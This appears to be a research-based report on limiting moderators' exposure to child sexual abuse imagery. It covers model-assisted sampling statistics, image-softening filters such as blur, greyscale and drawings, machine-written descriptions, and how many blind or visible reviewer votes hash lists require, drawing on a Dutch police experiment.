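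Suppose the second model labels 48% of 10,000 flagged images abusive. Human reviewers then open and label another 77 images, chosen at random from the same flags, and the model labels those 77 too. Its labels differ from the reviewers' on four images, with three harmless images labeled abusive and one abusive image labeled harmless. The model has therefore overcounted abusive images by a net two in 77, or 2.6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 45.4%.

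The margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the disagreements ÷ n + variance of the model's labels ÷ N).

If the model labels a very large number of images, the second term is close to zero. With 5% disagreement, split evenly between the two kinds of mistake, the variance of the disagreements is 0.05. For a margin of five points, people then need to open 1.96² × 0.05 ÷ 0.05², or about 77 images, compared with 380 in an ordinary sample. At 44% precision, viewings of abuse fall from 169 to about 34. If the model labels only 1,000 images, people need to open about 124.

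This is the largest saving available for measuring precision, but it requires, among other things, a good second model. With 20% disagreement the human sample rises to about 307, and at 25% the method is no better than ignoring the model. Even at 5%, a sample of 77 will contain only about four disagreements, which is little data for estimating a margin of error, so a cautious auditor would open more than 77 images.

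The auditor can limit the damage from a weak model by giving its labels less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the model is biased. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Lunch* that choosing the weight from the same few human labels used for the estimate can give a worse result than using the human labels alone. For the model's labels to help when the data follow a bell curve, their correlation with people's labels has to exceed 1 ÷ √(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 human labels and 0.12 with 77. A model that disagrees with people 5% of the time would have a correlation of about 0.9, well above both thresholds. They also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and compute the estimate tends to make the reported margin of error too narrow.

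The human sample must also be random and come from the same kind of traffic as the images the model labels. If people open only the cases where the model seems unsure and the results aren't reweighted, the correction will be wrong. The second model must not have trained on the images in the human sample, or it will look more accurate than it is. For CSAM, it would also have to run inside the service or at an authorised body, because sending the images to an outside AI company could be a crime.

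Prediction-powered inference does little to help measure rare misses. Suppose that the second model is excellent and is wrong about only one unflagged image in 1,000. Even if reviewers viewed 3,000 images, the margin of error would be about 0.11 percentage points, which is more than 100 times the true rate of missed abuse in the earlier example (0.001%).

Auditors can combine machine labels with targeted human checks and early stopping. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, using a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. They needed about 870 human labels for a confidence interval ten percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best existing method of the same kind. But an ordinary sample of fixed size needs at most about 385 labels for an interval of that width at 95% confidence.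 For an audit of abusive images, the more sophisticated method is justified only if being able to stop at any time is worth hundreds of extra viewings.

### Measuring rare harm with language models

Pinterest's system goes further than prediction-powered inference and has a language model do nearly all the labelling. The model receives each sampled image or video with a written policy that experts have reviewed, and returns a label and a short reason. It labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each of the three policy areas that Dobi and colleagues describe. Before a new measurement is put into use, staff compare the model's results with the majority vote of three people. After that, people check a random part of each day's sample.

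Dobi and colleagues say this minimises human exposure to harmful content, which is plausible given the volumes. They don't publish how many posts people still open, so outsiders can't calculate the reduction. They also keep the absolute prevalence figures confidential. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), a companion paper, describes how Pinterest reuses the same daily labels to measure the effects of its product experiments, so it doesn't have to label a new sample for each one.

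The main danger is false positives. Suppose that 0.1% of views go to violating posts, and that the model catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts. It will report a prevalence of about 0.19%, nearly double the truth, because the harmless posts are so numerous. Missed violations matter much less, since they can lower the estimate by only a tenth. If the auditor knows both error rates, a standard correction recovers the true figure:

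true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate).

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to estimate the error rates from a set of human-labelled images. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the model is weak, because the denominator approaches zero. It also notes that one human-labelled set can in principle be used for several systems, if the model makes the same kinds of error on each. An auditor comparing two detection tools might therefore need people to view only one set of images.

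When harm is rare, the correction is also very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the auditor in this example assumed a rate of 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the corrected prevalence would be about 0.16%. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, reviewers would have to view about 15,000 harmless posts. Few of those posts would distress anyone, but on a private service each viewing would intrude on a user's privacy.

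At the rate of missed CSAM in the earlier example, a language model this accurate would produce more than 100 false alarms for every abusive image it found. It could not measure the misses on its own, but it could help people find them. If a million unflagged images included ten abusive ones, the model would pick out about 1,000 harmless images and nine abusive ones. People could find those nine by opening about 1,009 images instead of a million. This assumes that the model is as good at spotting images the detector missed as it is at spotting others. It may well not be, since Gao and colleagues cite evidence that different language models often make the same mistakes, and a detector and a language model could also miss the same images.

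## Blurring, greyscale and other ways of showing less

When a person has to judge an image, the service can limit how much of it they see. Meta lets its moderators blur images or remove the colour, and *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of the company's key protections. These tools are cheap, but there is only weak experimental evidence for the intuitive idea that less vivid images do less harm, and a blur that reviewers can't remove makes them less accurate.

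### Greyscale and blur in a working review queue

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) tested greyscale and blurring on Google reviewers doing their ordinary work. Each reviewer saw normal images for two weeks and altered ones for the next two. One group of 76 saw pictures in greyscale and could switch the colour back on. Another group of 37 saw blurred pictures and could hover the mouse over one to see the original. After each two-week period, both groups filled in PANAS, a mood questionnaire covering ten positive emotions, such as feeling excited, and ten negative ones, such as feeling scared.

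Reviewers reported more positive emotion after the greyscale fortnight and less after the blurred one. Neither greyscale nor blurring measurably affected negative emotion. In their comments, reviewers suggested that greyscale softened the images, while the blur was frustrating to work with. They still flagged the most violent images effectively in greyscale.

Everyone saw the normal images first, so a change in the queue between the two fortnights could also have affected their mood. Reviewers may have expected the new display to help. Feeling more positive also doesn't necessarily mean being less distressed, since someone can enjoy work more and still have intrusions.

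### Blur that reviewers can adjust

*Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) compared six ways of displaying images, with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker sorted nine pictures: three sexual, three violent or gory, and three harmless. Some were photographs and others were synthetic images such as cartoons. The table shows each display's accuracy relative to the unblurred one, and how many workers agreed that they would feel emotionally drained by such work.

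| Display | Difference in accuracy | Would feel drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | −11.5 points | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | −26.9 points | 19% |
| Strong blur with a slider to adjust it | −4.5 points | 36% |
| Strong blur, a click clears a small area for good | −1.6 points | 51% |
| Strong blur, hovering clears a small area briefly | +0.4 points | 18% |

The fixed blurs made workers much less accurate. With the three adjustable displays, accuracy did not differ reliably from the unblurred version. No display significantly changed how long people took. Das and colleagues recommend the hover display, whose users had significantly lower overall exhaustion scores than workers who saw unblurred images. Workers with the slider reported more positive emotion than those who saw unblurred images. None of the adjustable displays reduced negative emotion.

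The exhaustion result is less solid than it looks. Workers sorted nine pictures and then had to imagine doing the job for a living. The whole task, including the questionnaire, took about 14 minutes. The percentages imply that 12 of 30 people expected to feel drained without the blur, compared with 7 of 38 with the hover display. The researchers counted clicks and mouse movements but do not report how much of each picture workers uncovered, and someone who sweeps the mouse across a whole picture still sees all of it, a piece at a time.

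Google's reviewers could also hover over a blurred image, but they disliked the blur. Their hovering revealed the whole image, so the blur mostly added a step before they saw it as usual. They also used the blur for two weeks, long enough for a minor annoyance to build up.

### Photographs turned into drawings

An AI filter can redraw a photograph instead of blurring it. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery Using AI Filters* (Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2023) tested three such filters and two kinds of blur on 107 people, most of them journalists and human rights investigators. More than half of the participants encountered disturbing content at least several times a week. The AI filters used style transfer, in which a model gives one picture the look of another. They made photographs look like a grey drawing, a lightly coloured drawing or a Renaissance painting.

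In the first part, participants saw five images, each with a different filter. They described what they saw and rated seven negative feelings from 1 to 5, then rated the originals the same way. In the second part, they saw four more images, each in all five versions, and rated how disturbing each was from 1 to 5.

| Filter | Negative feelings: original | Negative feelings: filtered | Could describe the image | How disturbing, second part |
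|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey drawing | 2.16 | 1.50 | 97% | 1.98 |
| Coloured drawing | 1.60 | 1.32 | 82% | 2.44 |
| Painting | 2.32 | 1.44 | 81% | 2.69 |
| Blur over everything | 2.05 | 1.52 | 7% | 3.00 |
| Blur over the disturbing part | 2.53 | 1.88 | 96% | 3.37 |

The grey drawing did best overall. It reduced negative feelings by 30%, and 104 of the 107 participants could still say what the picture showed. The painting reduced negative feelings more, by 38%, but some people found the painting itself disturbing.

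The first part doesn't allow a fair ranking of the filters, because each one altered a different image. The coloured drawing had the mildest original, so there was the least distress to remove. The second part solves this problem, but a participant who had seen the drawing of a scene knew what the blurred version concealed. This may be why a blur that hid nearly everything still scored 3.00.

Participants rated the partial blur highest (3.49 out of 5) when asked which filter they would use at work, ahead of the grey drawing (3.00). Many said they would still have to see the original eventually. Several suggested looking at a filtered version first to prepare themselves, or using one for repeat viewings. The study did not test whether a filtered preview makes the original less upsetting, because nobody saw the originals without a preview.

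There is similar evidence for video. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* compared six techniques for moderators of harmful videos and found that turning the footage into a cartoon significantly reduced negative emotions.

### The experiments that counted intrusions

*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies that directly measured whether images come back to mind later, which mood ratings don't show. Both studies were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting data. Participants came from Mechanical Turk, and few had moderation experience. They judged 32 images against rules modelled on Facebook's. Twenty-four of the images were unpleasant, showing, for example, dead bodies, self-harm and cruelty to animals. Afterwards,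 participants read neutral science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind uninvited. They also rated their anxiety and mood before and after the task.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 309 people to see normal, greyscale or blurred images. Anxiety rose and mood worsened by about the same amount in all three groups. The blur group reported 1.42 times as many intrusions as the group that saw normal images, and the greyscale group 1.13 times as many, but neither difference was statistically reliable. The 95% confidence interval for blur ran from 0.94 to 2.12 times the rate for normal images, so the data are compatible with anything from a 6% reduction to slightly more than a doubling. For greyscale, the interval was 0.75 to 1.69, which is compatible with a reduction of up to a quarter.

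In the second study, 365 people chose their own format, as Meta's moderators can. Only 30% chose greyscale or blur. Those who did averaged 8.8 intrusions, compared with 9.2 among people who chose normal images, and the two groups' anxiety and mood changed by similar amounts. The people who chose greyscale or blur found their intrusions more distressing.

That second result is harder to interpret than the first because people who choose a milder format are probably more sensitive to such images, and might have done worse than everyone else without it. So the milder format may have helped them even if their scores were similar to everyone else's. The first study avoids this problem because it randomly assigned what each participant saw.

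Many participants believed the milder format had worked. Of those who chose greyscale, 68% said it made the images less powerful, though their scores were no better. McDonough and colleagues found a similar gap between belief and results when they asked 100 people to imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the images, a technique that guides for journalists recommend. These people had about as many intrusions as the 102 who received no instruction to do this, although they described them as less vivid, less unwanted and less intrusive. Forty of the 100 thought the glass helped, but their anxiety rose by 6.2 points on a scale from 6 to 24, compared with 3.7 points among the other 60.

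More anxious people may have been keener to believe in the technique, so this result doesn't show that believing in it did harm. It is still a reason for a service not to judge a display by asking reviewers whether they feel it protects them.

### Why the results differ

The experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Google's reviewers and the workers with adjustable blur reported gains in positive emotion but no fall in negative emotion. Lewitzka and colleagues found no change in either. The main exception is the work on drawings and cartoons, which used a different filter. In the study of drawings, the same people rated both the filtered and the original images. Seeing a mild version first may make the original seem worse, and participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find.

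Control over each image may matter too. In the second study by Lewitzka and colleagues, people made one choice that applied to all 32 images, whereas a slider or hover display lets them decide for each image. But control alone can't be enough, because workers who cleared the blur by clicking also had it, and more of them expected to feel drained than in any other group. The control probably has to be easy to use. None of these experiments counted intrusions with an adjustable blur, the most promising version of the idea.

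The participants and the material also differed. The crowd workers saw nine or 32 images, whereas Lewitzka and colleagues cite an estimate that professional moderators assess 700 to 2,000 difficult items a day. A small benefit or a small annoyance might add up over months. Neither the crowd-work experiments nor the study of journalists used CSAM. Lewitzka and colleagues argue that if removing visual detail doesn't help with milder images, that is a reason to doubt it helps with worse ones. Their task did upset people, so there was distress for the filters to reduce. Still, experienced reviewers might react differently to blurred CSAM, and five minutes of monitoring can't show whether an image comes back to mind three weeks later.

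### Do viewers imagine what they can't see?

Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that people mentally fill in what a filter removes. Someone may mistake a sleeping person in a blurred image for a corpse, or a dark puddle in a greyscale image for blood. In their first study, participants who saw blurred images rated their effort to imagine the missing details at 3.8 out of 4, while those who saw greyscale images rated their effort to imagine the colours at 2.8. One participant in the study of drawings complained that some filters "make you imagine whatever you want".

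This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. The two groups answered differently worded questions, and nobody varied how much people imagined. In the second study, people who saw altered images had less clear mental pictures afterwards than those who saw normal ones (2.8 against 3.2 out of 4), so imagination did not fully replace the missing detail.

A simpler possible explanation is that knowing what the pictures showed upset participants. The researchers adjusted the blur, or replaced the image, whenever pilot participants couldn't tell what a picture showed, so participants usually knew what they were looking at. If that knowledge upset them, any display clear enough for a correct decision would still do much of the harm. If imagination is the main problem, a clear drawing should be better than a blur because it leaves less to guess. An experiment could test this by showing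 people drawings and blurs of the same images and counting intrusions.

### Does judging the meaning make it worse?

Reviewers have to think about what an image means, which might make them remember it better than if they only glanced at its visual details. Some guides to handling traumatic images advise people to concentrate on details such as clothing instead of faces. If this advice works, services might want to ask reviewers narrow questions about an image's appearance so that they think less about its overall meaning.

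In *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation*, Lewitzka, Bridgland and Takarangi (2026) ran three experiments on whether the task people do while viewing images changes how the images affect them. In the first two, with 222 and 225 participants, people judged either the content or the composition of images. In the first experiment, those who judged content had fewer intrusions, and rated them as less unwanted and less emotionally intense. In the second, the groups did not differ. The third experiment, with 221 participants, compared judging content with simply looking. Those who only looked had a greater increase in negative mood, but the groups did not otherwise differ.

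Judging meaning did not make intrusions worse in any of the three experiments. The one apparent benefit did not recur, so there is no good reason to claim that judging meaning protects people. Reviewers can therefore be asked directly whether the content is harmful. The results don't support asking about layout instead, which would also make errors more likely.

### A display that reveals the image in steps

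These findings suggest a screen that starts with information about the file and shows more of the image only when the reviewer needs it:

| Step | What the reviewer gets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | File history and match data | Requires no viewing, but none of these experiments tested it |
| 2 | A machine-written description | Untested as a substitute for viewing |
| 3 | A greyscale image or line drawing | Better mood in some studies; no fewer intrusions with greyscale in the study by Lewitzka and colleagues |
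| 4 | One region at a time | Accurate and less tiring in the short test by Das and colleagues |
| 5 | The full image | The standard against which to test the other steps |

None of these experiments tested the whole sequence. It combines parts that researchers studied separately, and those parts may not work well together.

The file history would include which tool raised the flag, how close any hash match was, earlier verdicts on identical copies and the category recorded on the hash list. The reviewer can learn little from this about a new image that a classifier has flagged, so the later steps matter most for such images.

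For the fourth step, software could choose which regions to keep covered. Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse*, developed a detector for private body parts to help classify images, and tested it on images from an online tool for reporting illicit content. A review screen could use the locations it detects to cover those areas and leave the face and surroundings visible, so a reviewer might recognise a harmless beach photograph without uncovering anything. This use is untested, and if the detector missed an area, the reviewer would see it without warning.

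Reviewers should be able to go straight to the full image at any point, because four partial looks at an abusive picture followed by a full one could easily be worse than one quick look. Covering an image can also make people anxious before they see it. Lewitzka and colleagues cite research finding that Instagram's sensitive-content screens did this without softening people's reactions to the picture underneath.

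Showing less may also spare reviewers mainly the harmless images. In the earlier example, a classifier flags 180 images a day, 80 of them abusive. Suppose reviewers can dismiss 70 of the 100 harmless images from a drawing, but need the full image to grade each abusive one for a report. They open 110 full images instead of 180, but still see all 80 abusive ones. The display protects users' privacy and reduces unnecessary viewing, but does little to protect reviewers. It can do more for them only if they can also confirm abuse before opening the full image.

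Early confirmation may be enough for a service to remove an image, since removal doesn't require knowing everything about it. But if the service reports the image after its reviewer saw only a blurred version or read a description, American police might still need a warrant to open the original. The service should therefore record which version the reviewer saw, rather than just marking the file as viewed.

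Until there is evidence that reduced images cause fewer intrusions, a service should count each look at one as a full viewing. The example then saves no viewings, because the reviewer still looks at some version of all 180 images. Only the first two steps can reduce the number of viewings.

### Machine-written descriptions

The second step would help most if it worked. A vision-language model, which generates text about images, might describe a picture as showing two clothed children and an adult beside a swimming pool. The reviewer could then dismiss the flag without opening the picture. Recent work shows that people already use such models for related tasks, but not that reviewers can safely rely on a description instead of viewing the picture.

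*Needle in a case* (2026) evaluated machine-written captions for searching large image collections in forensic investigations. An investigator types a query, and the software looks for matching captions. The study compared this with CLIP, a model that matches text to images without writing captions. A caption can be good enough for a search and still omit the detail that decides whether the image is abusive. Investigators normally open the search results, so they don't have to judge an image from its caption alone.

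*Neglected Risks* (2025) used a vision-language model to answer questions about images, in order to find and remove pictures of children from AI datasets. Its tests included 100,000 pictures from Open Images V7, a public dataset. Fixed questions suit a review screen better than free descriptions because the answers are easier to check. But deciding whether a child is present is only part of deciding whether an image is CSAM, and wrongly removing a picture from a dataset does far less harm than wrongly dismissing a report of abuse.

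Forensic Focus' *Repeated Exposure To Explicit Material Is No Longer Unavoidable* announces S21 AI Describe, a commercial offline tool from Semantics 21 that writes structured descriptions of CSAM images for investigators in seconds. According to Forensic Focus, investigators had already used the capability, but the announcement is not evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

The announcement mainly addresses a narrower problem, which is that investigators often have to describe the same image in several reports and look at it again each time. If one person checks the machine's description against the image, colleagues can reuse the text. This is the safest way to start, because the person checking can correct mistakes. Using a description in place of the first viewing is much riskier, because nobody has checked it.

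The worst error would be to leave out what makes the picture abusive. If the description mentions only a bedroom and a child, the reviewer has no way of noticing the omission. Reviewers could also mistake an estimated age, such as "a girl of about 18", for an observation. The age-estimation system described earlier was several years out, on average, for older teenagers. The model may also miss the same things as the classifier.

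Text can also hurt reviewers, as some CSAM reviewers told Spence and Bifulco, and a vivid description leaves them to imagine the scene. A short form is probably better than a narrative. It could list the number of people, a range for each person's apparent age, their clothing and the setting, and allow "unclear" as an answer. Reviewers could also read the form before opening the image, so that they know what to expect. Sarridis and colleagues cite research in which more informative content warnings were better at deterring people from looking. Reviewers still have to make a decision, but a description might help them choose when to open an image or whether to ask a colleague to take it.

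### What reviewers may miss at low detail

Fixed blur most clearly reduces accuracy. If the 11.5-point loss from medium blur carried over to the 80 abusive images in the daily example, reviewers would misjudge about nine more of them, or about 22 more with strong blur. These numbers are only illustrations, because the workers in that experiment sorted pictures into broad categories, which is easier than judging a teenager's age.

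Lewitzka and colleagues found that blurring and greyscale barely reduced people's ability to recognise clear violations. Of 14 such violations, participants in the first study recognised an average of 13.6 in normal images, 13.5 in blurred ones and 13.4 in greyscale. But the researchers had already adjusted or replaced images that people couldn't identify when blurred, and they excluded participants who missed more than three of the 14 or wrongly flagged a neutral or ambiguous picture. The result shows that people can recognise obvious violations in images chosen to remain identifiable when blurred, but it doesn't measure how many borderline cases a service's reviewers would get wrong.

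None of these experiments measured judgements of age, pose or context in possible CSAM. What each filter removes gives some idea of where mistakes are likely:

| Judgement | Where errors are likely |
|---|---|
| Age | Blur hides facial features and signs of physical development; a drawing filter may make a face look older or younger |
| Pose | Strong blur can hide whether people are touching; a single region can hide how they are positioned |
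| Context | A single region can hide the setting or another person; blur can hide objects that explain the scene |
| Real or AI-generated | Blur and drawing filters remove or replace the fine texture that a reviewer may need to examine |

Greyscale should impair these judgements least because it keeps shapes and fine detail, though it can make blood or bruising harder to recognise. Drawings need caution despite the 97% figure, because a participant could correctly say that a picture showed a dead man on the floor without being able to tell whether he was 17 or 25. Reviewers should normally see an adolescent's face in full detail before they dismiss an image, because adolescents' ages are hard to judge even from a clear photograph.

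### Measuring the loss before adoption

A service can test a reduced display on its live queue without asking reviewers to open any extra images. For each image already due for review, the reviewer first sees the reduced version and gives a provisional verdict, with "can't tell" as an option. The reviewer then opens the full image and gives a final verdict. Comparing the two verdicts shows how often the reduced version would have led to a mistake.

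The service should count errors in each direction separately. If reviewers wrongly dismiss none of the first 300 images that turn out to be abusive, the rule of three from the previous section gives 95% confidence that they would wrongly dismiss fewer than 1% of such images. At 80 abusive images a day, collecting 300 takes about four days. If a fifth of those images show adolescents, collecting 300 of that kind takes nearly three weeks, but this group needs its own count because mistakes are most likely there and an overall average could hide them. The same comparison works for descriptions, as long as the reviewer commits to a verdict before seeing the picture.

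The provisional verdict may influence the final one. The service can check for this by sending a random share of images straight to full view and comparing the results. Reviewers may also take less care when they know that the full image is coming, so the test could exaggerate the loss. The service should also record "can't tell" answers and the time spent on each version. If reviewers avoid mistakes only by nearly always asking for the full image, the display barely reduces what they have to see.

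Testing whether the display protects reviewers takes longer. Each reviewer could use the old and new displays for two weeks apiece, in random order, with a similar number of abusive images in both periods. A short daily diary of intrusions would show more than a mood questionnaire at the end. Google's 2019 experiment used most of this design but kept the order fixed and did not count intrusions. Repeating it with an adjustable blur or a drawing filter would show how the displays that now look most promising affect the people who would have to use them.

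## How many reviewers should see each image

If three people must agree before an image's hash goes on a list, the image is viewed at least three times, even if the screen shows very little of it. Organisations that keep hash lists accept the repeated viewing mainly because many services remove matches without checking them, so one wrong entry can do harm in many places. Rottier and colleagues interviewed 14 experts from seven organisations, including hotlines and police forces, who also gave other reasons: national laws differ, age and pose are hard to judge, and distracted reviewers press the wrong key.

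Expert organisations don't agree on how many reviewers are enough. INTERPOL's *Blocking and categorizing content* requires three independent reviewers for its Baseline list, which covers serious abuse of prepubescent children and is meant to contain images that are illegal in all 196 member countries. The IWF said in its 2021 annual report that three trained experts had looked at each image on its list. It now requires at least two, according to its *Image Hash List*.

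### What another vote costs

In *Beyond Accuracy*, the master's thesis behind the study, Rottier (2025) quotes one police expert's estimate for a database in which most items had only one vote. Getting three votes on each of about 2.5 million images and videos would take five million more viewings, or 300 to 600 working days. The expert called this impossible to ask of staff, even though the estimate allows only about two to three and a half seconds per viewing. At ten seconds each, the work would take more than 1,700 eight-hour days.

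Waiting for more votes can also cause viewings elsewhere, because services' own reviewers may have to open copies of an image until its hash is on the list. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Project Arachnid* (2021) reported a backlog of 32.9 million suspected items, when analysts had assessed just under five million. For the same number of viewings, a team that needs two votes per item can finish 50% more items than a team that needs three.

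### Five organisations, five procedures

Rottier and colleagues describe the rules of five organisations that keep hash lists, without naming them:

| Organisation | Votes required | Earlier votes visible? | Hashes on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three | No | 2 to 10 million |
| B | No set number | Unknown | 2 to 10 million |
| C | Three | Yes | Under 500,000 |
| D | One, two, three or more, depending on the image | In some workflows | 2 to 10 million |
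| E | Two, formerly three | Yes | Over 10 million |

The third column's distinction between blind and non-blind review is not clear-cut. Reviewers at A can see how many votes an image has received but not what those votes were. The study calls this blind, but it calls much the same arrangement at C non-blind. At D, the software groups related images, which can let reviewers guess how colleagues voted even when the votes are hidden.

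C lists only severe abuse of real children under 13 and requires three votes on every image. D requires several votes for ambiguous images, particularly those of children aged 14 and over. D's rule makes better use of reviewers because it reserves extra viewings for the images on which a second or third opinion is most likely to differ. The best argument for C's rule, and for INTERPOL's, is that companies and police in many countries may act on such a list without checking it again.

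### The Dutch police experiment

Rottier and colleagues ran an experiment with the Dutch National Police in May 2025 to measure how often experts agree. A police reviewer had already classified 2,031 images and videos as CSAM, animal pornography or "other". Two more reviewers, who do this work every day, classified them again. For the first 1,000 items they voted blind, knowing an earlier vote existed but not what it was. For the remaining 1,031 they took turns voting second and third, and opened a tab that showed the earlier votes. The police system groups near-copies, so the results cover 1,140 file entries in the blind part and 1,373 in the second part.

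The two reviewers agreed on 89.4% of entries when they voted blind and on 97.1% when they could see earlier votes. But they each labelled about four fifths of the blind entries CSAM, so they would often have agreed even if they had assigned those labels at random. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

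A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the blind part, one reviewer chose CSAM for 80.6% of entries and the other for 81.3%. By chance, both would choose it for 0.806 × 0.813, or 65.6%, of entries. Adding the other two categories brings chance agreement to 67.9%. The reviewers actually agreed on 89.4% of entries, so kappa is (0.894 − 0.679) ÷ (1 − 0.679), or 0.670. When reviewers could see earlier votes, kappa was 0.893.

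Kappa can mislead when two sets of material contain different mixtures of categories. Under blind review, kappa was 0.601 for images and 0.812 for videos, which Rottier and colleagues take as a sign that videos give clearer cues. But the reviewers agreed on nearly the same share of each, 89% of images and 91% of videos. Nearly a quarter of the videos were animal pornography, a category the reviewers rarely disputed. The videos were therefore spread more evenly across categories, which lowers the agreement expected by chance and so raises kappa. If we leave out everything that either reviewer labelled animal pornography, the tables in the thesis show 89% agreement for both images and videos. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that CSAM is easier to recognise in a video.

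### Agreement can come from copying

Seeing another reviewer's vote can draw a reviewer's attention to something they overlooked, but it can also tempt them to copy. Copying can increase both agreement and the number of harmless images that two reviewers call abusive. Suppose two reviewers judge 1,000 harmless images, and each, working alone, would wrongly call 50 of them abusive. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 905 images, including two or three that both get wrong. If the second reviewer copies the first, they agree on all 1,000, including 50 that both get wrong.

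The Dutch experiment can't show which of these happened, because nobody had an independent set of correct answers. A verdict counted as correct if all three reviewers agreed on it, which is how the Dutch police decide what goes on their list.

Some of the rise in agreement probably came from easier items rather than from seeing votes. The two parts used different items, and "other", the most disputed category, made up about 15% of one reviewer's labels in the blind part but 7% in the second. If the reviewers had agreed on each category in the second part as often as they did in the blind part, their overall agreement would have been 91.9%. The easier items may therefore explain about a third of the rise from 89.4% to 97.1%.

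In a discussion afterwards, one of the reviewers admitted looking at colleagues' answers when in doubt, and the pair said they were more willing to follow someone they knew and trusted. They also insisted that they would not follow a vote they couldn't defend in court. The results partly support this, since both of them rejected the first reviewer's verdict on 76 entries where they could see it.

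The two reviewers agreed slightly more often when reviewer A voted after reviewer B (98.0% of entries) than when B voted after A (96.2%). Rottier and colleagues suggest that A was more easily influenced. But the two orders also used different batches of material, and a gap this small could come from one batch being slightly harder.

Blind voting is safer for ambiguous images, where reviewers are most tempted to copy a colleague's vote. Rottier and colleagues would limit visible votes in police work to training and later discussion, but would accept them at hotlines and platforms when speed matters and there are safeguards. A system could keep some of the benefit of visible votes by showing a colleague's vote only after the reviewer has voted, and recording any change of mind separately.

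### What the third vote added

In the part with visible votes, all three reviewers agreed on 91.6% of entries, and at least one disagreed on the other 8.4%. These percentages are more reliable than the paper's counts, 1,257 and 126, which add up to ten more than the total of 1,373. Rottier's thesis gives 116 disputed entries, which fits both the total and the percentages.

The 8% measures only disagreement. The person who disagreed may have been wrong, or may have been the only one to recognise abuse. Rottier and colleagues discuss the figure as though it were a false-positive rate, and argue that such a rate would be unacceptable in a prosecution.

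A third vote also adds less than the full 8%, because two reviewers would have exposed most of these disputes by themselves. When three people split two against one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so two reviewers picked at random would have missed about a third of the disputes, or 2.8% of all entries.

### Why trained reviewers disagree

The two reviewers went back over 49 disputed items with the researchers. The reason they gave most often for disagreeing was whether an image belonged to a known series (22 times). Under Dutch case law, a neutral-looking picture can count as CSAM if it is clearly connected to sexual ones. A reviewer who recognised the setting or a logo would call the picture CSAM, while a colleague who had never seen the series would choose "other".

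Age came up 20 times. The reviewers looked for clues such as skin and teeth, and found age harder to judge when the picture was blurry or the person looked Asian to them. When they only suspected that someone was under 18, they tended to choose "other", but they did not all use the same threshold. In a British study, *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*, five police analysts judged 100 images and reached only moderate to good agreement on age.

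The reviewers disagreed about pose, framing and apparent intent 17 times, often for pictures of children who were at least partly clothed. One reviewer might think the camera drew attention to a child's body in a sexual way, while the other saw an ordinary family or beach picture. They also disagreed about whether a sexual caption could make a neutral picture illegal.

Adding a reviewer does little to make up for missing information. If two reviewers don't recognize a series, a third may not either, but software that links the image to the rest of the series could settle the question. Good records can also establish age. The IWF uses information about identified victims from the British government's Child Abuse Image Database to confirm that older teenagers are under 18. A system can show reviewers this kind of evidence while still hiding their colleagues' votes.

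Speed matters as well. One Dutch reviewer reported going through 120,000 images the day before, about four a second over eight hours, and had probably missed something. Two careful votes may well be worth more than three cast at that pace.

### Three rules for 100,000 items

The blind results make it possible to compare the cost of different rules:

| Rule | Viewings | What happens if the first two disagree |
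|---|---|---|
| Three votes on every item | 300,000 | The item stays off the list, at least for now |
| Two blind votes, and a third only if they disagree | About 211,000 | The third vote decides |
| Two blind votes only | 200,000 | The item stays off the list |

The middle figure assumes that two blind reviewers disagree on 10.6% of items, as they did in the experiment, which adds 10,600 viewings to the first 200,000. This rule saves 89,400 viewings compared with three votes on every item. In about 75,700 of those, a third person would have seen an item that two colleagues had already labelled CSAM. The Dutch police chose their sample to include a range of ages and severity, so reviewers working through an ordinary queue could disagree more or less often.

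Calling in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree can't catch a mistake that the first two share. They might both take an adult for a 17-year-old, which would put a lawful picture on the list, or both take a 17-year-old for an adult, which would leave abuse in circulation. If a third reviewer would disagree with each of the first two as often as they disagree with each other, the third would reject their shared verdict on about 5,300 of the 100,000 items. Getting three votes on every item would uncover those objections, but it would take about 17 extra viewings per objection, and some of the objections would themselves be mistaken.

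The rule that needs fewer reviews also allows an image onto the list when one of three reviewers thinks it is lawful. Organisation A would hold that image until another person also called it abusive. A list that companies use for automatic removal could apply Organisation A's rule only to disputed images and still settle clear ones with two votes.

Rottier and colleagues recommend letting reviewers mark an item as uncertain so that another reviewer looks at it too. This would catch some shared mistakes, because two people can give the same answer without being confident in it. If reviewers marked another 5% of items, the total would rise from 211,000 viewings to 216,000, still far below 300,000.

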